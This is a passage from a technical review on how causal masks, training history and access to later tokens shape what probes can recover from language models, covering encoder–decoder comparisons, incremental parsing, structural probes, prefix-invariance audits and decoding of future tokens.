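| Causal | Encoder | 87.6 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 48.4 |
| Causal | None | 88.2 | 39.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 |

On MNLI, the encoder beat both its causal partner and the causal model with 1 billion parameters, which scored 89.9. Missing information cannot explain this, because the label describes the whole text and a causal model's last state can draw on all of it. The causal model scored slightly lower after it was converted to bidirectional attention. At all six sizes, it also scored lower than the encoder that was converted to causal attention, so for MNLI the first round of training seems to matter more than the model's final attention mask.

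Retrieval shows the opposite pattern. At every size, the two models that ended up bidirectional beat the two that ended up causal. Conversion closed about two-thirds of the gap at 400 million parameters and more than nine-tenths at 1 billion.

On WinoGender, only the model that was bidirectional throughout did much better than guessing. Switching it to causal attention lowered its score by 16 points, but switching the causal model to bidirectional attention didn't raise its score. The effects of the attention mask and training history are therefore not additive, so no fixed share of the 15-point gap between the two original models can be attributed to access to later tokens.

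The causal model did best on the generative tasks, and at 1 billion parameters its lead over the encoder grew to 8.3 points. The encoder's score on these tasks was therefore well below what a ceiling for the causal model should have been. Weller and colleagues made the encoder generate text by putting three masked tokens at the end and having it repeatedly fill in the first one, which is unlike its training.

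Weller and colleagues conclude that continued training does not make up for starting with the wrong objective. This is fair for the amounts they tried, but 50 billion tokens is only 2.5% of the original training, and a longer conversion might do better.

### Two encoders with different histories

Training history can change a model's score even when the models being compared can attend to the same tokens. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, trained two copies of a French encoder on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text. One copy predicted masked tokens, while the other used a causal mask and predicted the next token. Both then predicted masked tokens for another billion tokens, so they ended up with the same architecture and full bidirectional attention.

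The copy that had been trained for a time as a causal model averaged 61.6% on eight biomedical tasks, compared with 58.9% for the other copy. The difference was larger when Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted an invented medical fact into a long document and trained a probe to detect it from the encoder's summary state. The probe was right 62.2% of the time on the copy with the causal phase and 51.6% on the other. Two probes can therefore differ by over 10 points even when both models have access to the same context.

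They also repeated the causal phase with some layers frozen. Freezing the lowest eight removed the benefit on the biomedical tasks, but freezing seven middle layers preserved it. In English the benefit was only 0.3 to 0.8 points, perhaps because the starting model had already been trained on a lot of biomedical text.

### Changing the mask

A cleaner comparison keeps the objective and data the same and changes only the mask. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) did this in *From Drop-off to Recovery* with models that answer questions about images. An image encoder divides the picture into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called an adapter converts these vectors, and a language model processes them in order from the top left to the bottom right. Under a causal mask, the language model's state at the first patch cannot draw on the vectors of the other patches.

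One version of the model was trained with the usual causal mask, and another with image patches able to attend to each other in both directions. A linear probe then predicted which of 150 categories, such as wall or sky, each patch showed.

| Patch | Accuracy with causal mask | Accuracy with bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 62.0% | 76.3% |
| Second | 68.5% | 79.3% |
| Third | 70.7% | 79.3% |

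The gap kept shrinking at later patches, so a modest number of neighbours seems to be enough. Averaging accuracy over all 576 patches in the image would hide almost all of this, because the differences at the first three patches add only about 0.06 percentage points to the average.

The 14-point gap at the first patch still depends on more than access to later patches. The two versions were trained separately, so each learned to work with its own mask. The image encoder was also bidirectional, so its vector for the first patch may have contained information about the rest of the picture before the language model received it. The causal score of 62% is therefore not an estimate of what can be learned from one isolated corner of an image, and the gap might have been larger if the encoder had processed each patch separately.

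Whole-image results suggest that the mask also affected training. On a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, bidirectional attention added 0.4 points with the CLIP image encoder, 0.3 with DINOv2, and 5.9 with SigLIP. The SigLIP gain seems too large to come from a few patches at the start.

In a separate test, Wu, Kim and Akata changed the attention mask of a trained model without retraining it. They chose images in which the probe mistook parts of a ceiling for sky, then blocked all attention to the patches labelled "sky". The remaining errors disappeared faster from layer to layer. Blocking the patches correctly labelled "ceiling" had the opposite effect. Because the weights stayed the same, these differences must come from what each patch could attend to.

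### Removing the mask from Llama

In *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 to classify texts with and without its causal mask. The tasks were to classify sentiment into two grades (SST2) or five (SST5), the topic of news articles (AGNews), and the outlook in financial tweets (Twitter-Fin).

| Task | Training texts | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 13B, masked | 13B, unmasked |
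|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,300 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| AGNews | 120,000 | 95.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Twitter-Fin | 9,938 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| SST5 | 8,540 | 62.3% | 60.5% | 62.2% | 53.0% |

Extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so the 9-point drop on SST5 for the 13-billion-parameter model must come from computation or training. Li and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained with a mask needs many examples to adapt to working without it. The 7B results fit this explanation, since removing the mask helped on the two larger datasets and hurt on the two smaller ones. But the 13B model also lost 4 points on SST2, which has plenty of examples, so other factors probably contribute.

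The two versions also produced their answers differently. The masked model used the last token's state, while the unmasked model took the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens' states.

Later words should matter more when a model has to label each word separately. In named-entity recognition, for instance, "Washington" may be a person or a place depending on the next word. Removing the causal mask improved results on this task by up to 18%. This is what one would expect if access to later words matters, although removing the mask also changed the computation.

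### Giving a causal model the text twice

A causal model can receive the later tokens without any change to its mask or weights if the text appears twice in its input. Springer and colleagues (2024) introduced this method and call the representations taken from the second copy echo embeddings.

Suppose the input is "The old man the boat. The old man the boat." The causal model's state at the second "man" can use "the boat" from the first copy. Its prefix contains the whole sentence, so it has the same ceiling as a full-sequence oracle.

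Comparing the state at the second "man" with the state at the first would mix access with computation, because the second copy also gives the model another pass over the words. For example, the state at the second "old" can depend on the first "man", which is impossible when the model processes the sentence once. A better comparison gives the model a second pass in both cases:

- The old man the boat / The old man
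- The old man / The old man

In both inputs, the final "man" follows an earlier copy of the prefix, but only the first input contains the later words. A probe that does better on the first input has therefore benefited from access to those words. The slash stands for a neutral separator, since a full stop after "The old man" might suggest that the sentence has ended.

The result would still be specific to one model. A causal model may predict the second copy by reproducing the first, without ever computing the part of speech of "man". A small difference would then show that the model made little use of the words after "man", even if those words determine its part of speech.

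### What FlowNIB proves and what it measures

*How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general reason why bidirectional models do better on language-understanding tasks. A later version, *FlowNIB* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2026), is named after their method for estimating mutual information.

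Let Z→ be the states of a left-to-right model at every position, and Z← those of a right-to-left model. They define the bidirectional representation as the two together:

Z↔ = (Z→, Z←)

Their theorem is that this pair has at least as much information about the label, and about the input text X:

I(Z↔; Y) ≥ I(Z→; Y)

I(X; Z↔) ≥ I(X; Z→)

The proof's only step is that someone who has Z→ and also receives Z← cannot become more uncertain on average. This is correct but has little to do with direction, since the same inequalities would hold if Z← came from another left-to-right model or were a list of coin tosses.

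For most transformers, the two sides are equal. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last state, which Z→ includes, almost surely identifies the whole text, so adding Z← provides no new information. An advantage can appear at a single position, where later tokens may add information about the label, but the chain rule already gives its size.

The theorem also does not apply directly to BERT, which has one vector per position rather than a left-to-right state with a right-to-left state attached. That vector could lose prefix information that a causal model keeps. The published version's abstract states the claim about real models more cautiously, as a hypothesis that bidirectional layers retain more useful signal at comparable capacity.

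The 2025 version adds a claim about effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the states vary in. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimension is:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Combining Z→ with Z← can lower d even when a matrix of the correlations between them is invertible, contrary to the claim. Suppose Z→ has two directions with variance 1, so d is 2. Adding a Z← with variances of 100 and 1 lowers d to 103² / 10,003, or about 1.06. The small correlations needed to make the matrix invertible barely change this figure.

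To estimate information in real models, Kowsher and colleagues train a network called a critic. It sees a text x with a state z and outputs a number T(x, z). It learns to give high numbers when the state came from that text and low numbers when it came from another. The estimate relies on this inequality:

I(X; Z) ≥ average of T over true pairs − log(average of exp T over shuffled pairs)

The estimate is exact for a perfect critic and lower for a weaker one. The procedure fine-tunes a language model, stores its states at every layer and trains critics on them. The training first concentrates on information about the text, then gradually shifts to information about the label.

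The estimates were higher for the bidirectional models, including some that were smaller than the causal models. Since practically all these models have states that identify their input, the differences probably reflect how easily a critic can use the states, which is closer to usable information than to mutual information. This is reasonable to measure, but the theorem does not cover it.

The 2025 version also divides the estimated information about the text by d². This makes comparisons harder to interpret, because stretching the states along one direction changes d without changing the mutual information. But the division probably did not create the bidirectional advantage, because Kowsher and colleagues report higher effective dimensions for bidirectional models, and dividing by a larger d² would lower those models' estimates.

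The task results come from published models that differ in all four respects. DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 184 million parameters, averaged 81.5% on nine classification tasks, while MobileLLM, a causal model with 600 million, averaged 76.6%. DeBERTa's average fell to 77.9% when the prediction came from its usual summary state instead of a masked token. The encoder had no clear advantage on six tasks that required predicting a number, with an average squared error of 0.197 compared with 0.193 for MobileLLM.

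### Grammar tests that score whole sentences

Graichen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In an analysis of 134 average scores, causal models scored 8.9 percentage points lower than bidirectional ones after adjustment for the amount of training data.

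Access is an unlikely explanation for most of this. In the example, "girls" comes before the pronoun, so a causal model already has the clue. In another pair, "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" goes wrong only at the last word, and a causal model can give "Mark" a low probability when it gets there. The score covers the whole sentence, and multiplying the probability of each token given the earlier ones gives the exact probability of the sentence:

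p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A perfect causal model would therefore lose nothing by processing the sentence from left to right. Graichen and colleagues likewise argue that access alone cannot explain the gap, and suggest that training in both directions produces better sentence representations.

The scoring method may contribute too. An encoder does not directly provide the probabilities in this product. A common substitute is to mask each word in turn, use the encoder to predict it from all the others, and add up the log probabilities. Suppose two words always occur together, in one sentence out of 1,024. Under the true probabilities, including the pair lowers a sentence's log probability by 10 bits. Under the substitute, it doesn't lower the score at all, because each word can be predicted with certainty from the other. With this substitute, the two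 kinds of model therefore rank sentences by different quantities.

The review found no BLiMP results for bidirectional models with more than 1 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, so it is unclear whether the gap persists in larger models. The gap also did not appear outside benchmarks. Across 1,577 other accuracy scores, causal models scored 1.8 points higher, with a standard error of about 3 points.

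### Running one oracle twice

To isolate access, a researcher can keep the oracle the same and change only its input:

1. Train a bidirectional model to predict the property at a marked position. In half of the training examples, delete everything after that position.
2. Run the trained oracle on each complete test text and record its log loss at the marked position.
3. Run it again on the prefix alone and record the log loss at the same position.
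4. Subtract the loss on the complete text from the loss on the prefix, and average the differences separately for each number of tokens still to come.

Both runs use the same weights, and each token can attend to every other token in the input. In the earlier illustration, 99 of 100 sentences beginning "The old man" use "man" as a noun. An ideal oracle given only those words assigns 99% to "noun". Its loss is 0.014 bits on each of the 99 ordinary sentences and 6.64 bits on the one where "man" is a verb, an average of 0.08 bits. If the oracle makes no errors on complete sentences, the measured value of the later words is also 0.08 bits.

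As with two separate oracles, unequal errors in the two runs would distort the difference. Training the oracle on both shortened and complete texts helps keep the errors similar. Deleting the later tokens, instead of replacing them with blanks, avoids revealing the length of the full text.

Cases with a known answer can serve as checks. At the last token, the two inputs are identical, so the difference must be exactly zero. It should also be close to zero for a property that the prefix determines. On the two-word texts from the topic example, the difference at the first word should be 0.11 bits.

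The prefix run also gives a fairer comparison with the causal model. Suppose that, at the first word of those texts, the oracle extracts 0.39 bits about the topic given both words and 0.28 bits given only the first, while a probe on a causal model extracts 0.20 bits. Access to the second word accounts for 0.11 bits of the 0.19-bit gap, and differences in computation, objective, data and the probe account for the other 0.08 bits. Building the oracle from one of Weller and colleagues' encoders and probing its causal partner would also remove the difference in pretraining data.

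## Syntax read from left to right: a case with every kind of probe

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Some parsers process the whole sentence before answering and others have to answer word by word, so comparing the two shows how much access to later words helps on a real task. Parsing also shows how easily a probe can reintroduce information from later words. One widely used syntax probe compares states from the whole sentence, even when researchers want to know what a causal model represents partway through.

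### How far incremental parsers fall behind

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The dog barked", "The" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked". The usual score is the percentage of words for which the parser finds the right head.

Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) built parsers for twelve languages, with every parser component working strictly from left to right (*On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*). For comparison, they paired bidirectional encoders with the same kinds of decoder, the component that turns the encoder's states into a tree. They also let the incremental parsers wait for one or two more words before each decision. The table gives the best score in each setting for six of the languages.

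| Language | No lookahead | One word | Two words | Bidirectional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 85.0 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| French | 84.7 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 94.7 |
| Hindi | 83.5 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 |
| English | 74.7 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 91.6 |
| Tamil | 69.7 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| Chinese | 64.4 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 87.5 |

Across all twelve languages, the incremental parsers without lookahead were 11.2 points behind on average. The gap ranged from 5.3 points in Telugu to 23.1 in Chinese. Two words of lookahead reduced the average gap to about 5 points.

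In Tamil, one extra word lowered the best score by 1.2 points, which must be an effect of training.

Some of the loss without lookahead depends on when the parser has to answer. One notation for trees labels each word with the position of its head, so at "dog" the parser must output "3" before it has read the third word. Another uses brackets, which complete the link only when "barked" arrives. Without lookahead, the labels that can point forwards averaged 65.3% and the brackets 75.4%. With one word of lookahead, the averages were 77.9% and 77.8%. Both notations describe the same trees, so most of the ten-point difference without lookahead seems to come from asking about a link too early.

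A follow-up study, *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024), measures lookahead more cleanly because it reports scores for one causal model, mGPT, at every delay. The task is to group words into nested phrases. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted phrases that are right with the share of true phrases that the parser finds. These results are for a decoder that adds each new word to a partial tree.

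| Language | mGPT, no lookahead | mGPT, one word | mGPT, two words | Bidirectional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 91.4 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 96.8 |
| English | 85.7 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| Swedish | 78.2 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 90.2 |
| German | 72.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Average of nine | 82.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 92.4 |

The first word of lookahead closed 4.5 points of the average 10.2-point gap, and the second closed only another 0.9. The remaining 4.8 points may come from words further ahead, but also from differences in objective and training data between mGPT and the encoder, XLM-RoBERTa.

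Ezquerro and colleagues also used a fully bidirectional parser as an "upper-bound baseline". On German it scored 88.9, while the bidirectional encoder with the incremental decoder scored 91.7, so this is another trained oracle that gave too low an upper bound.

### Syntax in five bits a word

A parser can sometimes wait before deciding where a word attaches. In "The Council approved the proposal on", the next word might be "Monday", which would give the time of the approval, or "taxes", which would give the proposal's topic. A parser that must attach "on" before seeing the next word has to guess. In *Learned Incremental Representations for Parsing*, Kitaev, Lu and Klein (2022) call such a guess speculative and design a representation that avoids it.

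Their system runs the sentence through GPT-2, a causal model, and replaces GPT-2's state at each word with one symbol from a small set. A second network then builds the tree from the symbols alone. On English newspaper text, the system scored 93.72 F1 with 32 symbols (5 bits per word) and 94.97 with 256 symbols (8 bits). An earlier parser that passed GPT-2's full states through bidirectional layers scored 95.10, so limiting each word to 8 bits barely lowered the score.

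Kitaev and colleagues varied the number of symbols and repeated the experiment with BERT in place of GPT-2. As a baseline, they also grouped words into clusters regardless of context and used each word's cluster as its symbol. These are F1 scores on development data.

| Symbols | Bits per word | GPT-2 | BERT | Word clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 27.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 65.9 |
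| 32 | 5 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 79.5 |
| 256 | 8 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 85.9 |

The bit counts are upper estimates of what this design needs for a given score. The system uses some symbols more often than others, so the symbols carry fewer bits than the maximum, and a better code might need fewer still. But the counts leave out what the second network has learned about English trees, which also helps it fill in the structure.

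The second network is bidirectional, so these scores describe what the symbols contain together once the sentence is complete. The two sentences about the Council have identical symbols up to and including "on". When Kitaev and colleagues ran the second network on that prefix, it attached "on" to "approved". Adding the symbol for "Monday" did not change the attachment, while adding the symbol for "taxes" moved it to "the proposal". The final tree is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 had resolved the attachment by the time it processed "on".

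Most structure is settled sooner. About half of all phrases were final when the word that completes their first part arrived, or one word later. The rest took longer, a few of them dozens of words. These figures are approximate because Kitaev and colleagues trained the second network only on complete sentences.

A parser loses much more accuracy when it has to commit at each word. With a method that attaches every word as soon as it is read, GPT-2's states gave 87.66 F1. Adding bidirectional layers on top of GPT-2 raised this to 94.53. The causal states contained most of the information needed for the tree, but often not at the word where this method had to use it.

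### A structural probe on GPT-2

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between a model's states match distances in the dependency tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path from one to the other. Their probe learns a single matrix B and predicts the distance between words i and j as:

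d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where h_i and h_j are the hidden states at the two words. To get a tree, the probe joins all the words using the links with the smallest total distance, called a minimum spanning tree.

Hewitt and Manning reported the percentage of links recovered and the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT-base scored 79.8% and 0.85. Word vectors passed through a bidirectional network with random weights scored 59.8% and 0.73, so the baseline for judging a high correlation is 0.73, not zero.

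*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy et al., 2022) applied the same probe to GPT-2. The correlation for the largest version, GPT-2 XL, was also 0.85. GPT-2 XL has more than ten times as many parameters as BERT-base, but the match is still surprising because GPT-2 never revises its states. It might seem to show that GPT-2 works out the tree as it reads.

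A probe could score well on a whole sentence and still predict distances in its first half poorly, because it uses states from every position. A ten-word sentence has 45 pairs of words, and only 10 of them lie within the first five words. The distances for the other 35 pairs each use at least one state from the second half.

One of Eisape and colleagues' examples shows how a later state can change the tree. In "Even though the band left the party went on", "the party" could be what the band left or the subject of a new clause until "went" appears. The probe linked "party" to "left" before "went" appeared, and to "went" afterwards.

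Suppose, for illustration, that the probe predicts these distances:

| Pair | Before "went" | After "went" |
|---|---|---|
| left – party | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| party – went | none yet | 1.0 |
| left – went | none yet | 1.2 |

The causal mask keeps the model's states at "left" and "party" fixed, so the distance between them stays at 1.3. When these are the only two words to join, the tree includes their link. Once "went" arrives, its links to the other two words are the shortest and are enough to join all three, so the tree drops the link between "left" and "party".

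Individual distances are more informative about the middle of a sentence than the whole tree is. The probed distance between two words depends only on the prefix up to the later word, so the information in that prefix limits how accurate the distance can be. A researcher studying what GPT-2 represents at "party" could compare the distances among the words up to that point, without using any later states.

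Researchers still use the full-sentence probe on causal models. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B before and after a change meant to improve their syntax. This is reasonable because all the versions have the same access to the sentence. The comparison can show that the change made trees easier to recover, but not at which word they became recoverable.

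The probe can also miss structure. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large tend to link words that are close together. Three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. A low score is therefore hardest to interpret on the links most likely to span a long stretch of text.

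### Probes for an unfinished parse

A spanning tree joins every word so far, so it cannot leave a word waiting for its head. It also gives one answer instead of a probability for each reading. To avoid both problems, Eisape and colleagues trained probes to predict the actions of a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack. At each step the parser can do one of three things:

- Read the next word and put it on top of the stack.
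- Make the top word the head of the word below it, and remove the lower word.
- Make the lower word the head of the top word, and remove the top word.

In "The dog barked", the parser reads "The" and "dog" and makes "dog" the head of "The". It then reads "barked" and makes "barked" the head of "dog". Before the parser reads each word, the stack describes the parse so far.

The geometric probe turns distances like those above into probabilities for the three actions. The MLP probe feeds the states of the top two words on the stack into a small neural network. The third design attends over all the states so far and the history of actions, without a stack.

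Eisape and colleagues parsed each sentence by keeping the ten most probable partial parses after each word and extending them using GPT-2's states. The MLP probe produced more accurate trees than the other two designs. The probe without a stack was better at predicting individual actions but worse at parsing. The accuracy of the finished tree is still a full-sentence score, because later words help to choose among the ten candidates.

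The stack can also reveal what comes next. Before reading "on", the parser must remove "proposal" from the stack if "on" will attach to "approved", and keep it if "on" will attach to "proposal". The correct stack at "on" therefore gives a probe evidence about whether "Monday" or "taxes" follows. Only a parser that builds its own stack is limited to information in the prefix.

The strongest evidence about GPT-2's state partway through a sentence comes from editing it. Eisape and colleagues nudged the hidden states in the direction that made one reading more probable according to the probe:

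new state = h + ε × (gradient of the probe's probability for that reading)

where ε is a small step. They made this change after the ambiguous prefix, then measured how probable GPT-2 found continuations such as "went on". With the MLP probe, pushing towards a reading generally made the matching continuation more likely. The effect was largest at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations in which "the party" starts a new clause became about eight times as likely. (The paper gives this as 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of twenty.)

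Eisape and colleagues edited the states before the model had processed any word after the prefix, so this result cannot depend on later words. But they describe the effects as small in absolute terms, and the other two probes did not produce the predicted effects.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that the probe assumes a mechanism the model is unlikely to have. They nevertheless used the MLP design on Pythia-70m, a small causal model, because few other syntax probes work on unfinished sentences. For prefixes such as "After the politician signed the bill", the probe gave a higher probability to the reading in which "the bill" is what the politician signed, but gave the other reading some probability at every layer.

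Hanna and Mueller then checked this without the probe, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's states into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. Some features responded to subjects and others to objects, and both were active at the ambiguous noun. When they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted the features that mark the ends of clauses, the model's preferred continuation switched from a comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. So the state at "bill" seems to contain both readings and to affect what the model predicts next.

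Questions asked after a sentence ends are a much weaker test of what a model represented partway through. Hanna and Mueller gave the larger Gemma-2-2b complete garden-path sentences with yes-or-no questions, such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled. Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for one kind of sentence and 70.9% for another. But the features behind these answers hardly overlapped with those behind its predictions at the ambiguous noun (0% and 0.2%), and editing the earlier features barely changed the answers.

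These experiments do not measure how close the model comes to the best reading that the prefix allows. The parser that Zhou and colleagues built to predict reading times could provide an estimate. It computes new probabilities for whole trees at every prefix, so it avoids label bias, a problem in parsers that score each action once, in which a later word cannot lower the score of an earlier decision. At "party", a researcher could compare the parser's probability for a link to "left" with the MLP probe's.

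### Probes that combine positions

The problem with the spanning tree applies to any probe that combines states from several positions. If the latest state that the probe uses is at position m, then:

I(all states used; Y) ≤ I(X≤m; Y)

The ceiling depends on the last position the probe can use, whatever position its answer is about.

| Probe | States behind its answer about word t | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
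| Linear probe at t | t | Prefix up to t |
| Structural-probe distance from t to a later word s | t and s | Prefix up to s |
| Spanning tree for the sentence | All positions | Whole text |
| Kitaev and colleagues' second network | All positions | Whole text |
| MLP action probe after word t, building its own stack | Up to t | Prefix up to t |
| Average of every state in the text | All positions | Whole text |

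A probe can use attention without causing the problem. Eisape and colleagues' probe without a stack attends over many states, but only those before the next word. If a similar probe attended over the finished sentence, the whole text would set the upper limit on what it could recover, even if it had the same number of weights.

Preparing the data can also bring in later states. For example, subtracting the average state of a text from each of its states gives every position some information about the ending. When the tokenizer splits a word, Hewitt and Manning average the states of its pieces. This is fine for claims about the whole word, but the result doesn't show what the model represented at the first piece.

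A label-smoothing step after the probe has the same effect. Suppose a separate linear probe at each word gives probabilities for that word's part of speech, and a program then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the sentence. In "The old man the boat", the probe at "man" uses only the prefix, but the program might change the published label to a verb because of the words that follow.

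### Changing the continuation

A simple test can detect this:

1. Choose a prefix ending at position t and two continuations that settle the property in opposite ways.
2. Run the causal model on both complete texts, and apply the whole probing procedure to each.
3. Compare the probabilities or distances that the procedure gives for position t, as well as its final answer.

The causal states up to t are the same in both texts, so if the reading at t changes, the procedure must be using something that comes later.

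"Even though the band left the party" could continue with "went on" or "I stayed". The structural probe's distance between "left" and "party" passes the test because it is the same in both texts. The spanning tree fails if it links the two words in only one text. When one text has "on Monday" and the other has "on taxes", Kitaev and colleagues' symbols up to "on" pass, but the tree built from the finished sequence fails.

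In a related experiment, Eisape and colleagues scored both readings of an ambiguous prefix together with endings that matched or contradicted each reading. All three probes gave a reading a lower probability when the ending contradicted it. A parser should do this by the end of the sentence, but it means the probability of the whole parse cannot measure what GPT-2 represented at "party".

The continuations should differ in length as well as meaning, in case the procedure uses the length of the text. A probe that gives the same output for every sentence would pass the continuation test, so it also helps to change a word inside the prefix. Replacing "left" with "performed", which cannot take "the party" as an object, should change a useful probe's output.

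If a procedure fails, the researcher can rerun it using only the states up to t, ideally after retraining the probe on prefixes. The model may still represent the property there, but the failed result can't show whether it does.

The test also assumes that the model is causal. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, apply the same idea to the model itself. They run it on two random token sequences that differ only in the last token, then compare the states at every earlier position in every layer. In a correct causal model the differences should be exactly zero, a property they call prefix invariance. In eight public models, they introduced 192 faults that let later tokens affect earlier states. Their audit found every fault and identified the right layer, while inspecting the attention masks found none.

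The audit also found real leaks in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which combine attention with another way of passing information between positions. Both process text in chunks, and an error in a widely used software library let information from later chunks reach earlier ones. The error affects the slower code that runs when certain optional software is missing, as it often is in research. A probe at a single position in such a model could exceed the prefix ceiling even though the probe itself was strictly causal.

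Two lessons from the audit also apply to probes. The leaks appeared only in texts longer than one chunk, which is 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, so they would not have appeared in the 48-token texts that Kim and colleagues used at first. Three Falcon-H1 models initially seemed to pass only because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for any input. Kim and colleagues discovered this when the audit also failed to find faults they had introduced on purpose. They now accept a clean result only if the audit can find such faults in the same loaded model.

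## Future text as the thing to be decoded

Later words can enter a syntax probe by accident, but other studies predict them on purpose. Researchers take a causal model's hidden state partway through a text and try to predict what the model will write next, from a few tokens to a whole paragraph. Papers often treat success as evidence that the model plans ahead. The prefix ceiling applies here too, but it also depends on how the software chooses tokens from the model's output.

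### Chance sets the ceiling

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Separate software then picks one, usually by a random draw. The model computes the hidden state before the draw, so the state cannot contain the result, which is future-only information.

Suppose that after "Her favourite city is" a model assigns 60% probability to "Paris" and 40% to "Rome". If the software samples the next word with these probabilities, no probe on the model's state can predict it correctly more than 60% of the time. Many systems first sharpen the probabilities using a setting called temperature, raising each one to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling. Others use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

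| How the software picks | Best possible accuracy | Uncertainty left, given the whole prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 1 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| Random draw, temperature 0.3 | 79% | 0.73 bits |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 bits |

The hidden state is identical in all three rows. Under greedy decoding the prefix determines the entire continuation, so the ceiling is 100% however far ahead the probe has to predict. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise a study's scores by itself.

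A high score may also mean only that the text is predictable. A probe that decodes "time, there was" from the state at "a" in "Once upon a" shows little more than that the state encodes the phrase so far, since almost anyone can continue it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed hidden states during written reasoning. For the next two steps, the true token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. Longer forecasts worked only on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a visible pattern.

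*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had models generate random samples and predicted future tokens from their hidden states. As a model's own output accumulated in the context, the share of variance explained rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and almost 1.0 for a Qwen model. The paper interprets this partly as the model settling into a plan. But a longer record of past choices would also make future tokens easier to predict from the text alone.

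### Decoding the token after next

In *Future Lens*, an early study of this kind, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J-6B, a causal model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New" and then "York", and they tried to recover "York" from the single state at "in".

*Future Lens* tests whether a single hidden state in GPT-J can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one. It starts with linear probes. It also copies the state into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checks whether that run produces the original continuation. The most successful version replaces the prompt with ten trained vectors, using a separate set for each layer. For the token after next, this method matched GPT-J's own prediction more than 48% of the time at some middle layers, compared with 20.1% for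 a bigram model, which uses only counts of token pairs.

GPT-J's continuations came from greedy decoding, so chance did not lower the ceiling. The test also included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy rose steeply with GPT-J's confidence in that next token:

| GPT-J's confidence in the next token | Accuracy on the token after next |
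|---|---|
| Below 30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| Above 90% | 95% |

This pattern is likely if much of the score comes from stock phrases and other easy continuations, but a model that had prepared its next few words might also produce it.

The comparison with the bigram model has another weakness. According to the equations in the paper, the second run also received the tokens GPT-J had already generated in the original context, so it had both the transplanted state and the word "New" when it predicted "York". Under greedy decoding, the score still cannot exceed the prefix ceiling, because the prefix already determines "New". But a middle-layer state may not yet encode that word, so the score overstates what the state alone provides. A better control would use the same trained prompt and the word "New", without the transplanted state.

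*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a linear version of the method at the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an". To choose well, the model needs some expectation about the following word. In late layers, the top five guesses for that word included the model's later prediction about 90% of the time, a much higher rate than for randomly chosen tokens. The study kept only cases in which the model's top predictions were the article and word that actually appeared, so the text again made the word easy to predict.

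### Five tokens' worth of a paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the whole next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at the blank line before it. They generated up to a million texts with the model at temperature 0.3 and saved these states from all layers. One decoder inserts the states into a fresh run of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and generates text from there. The other maps the states linearly to a vector, which a separate network, SONAR, turns into text.

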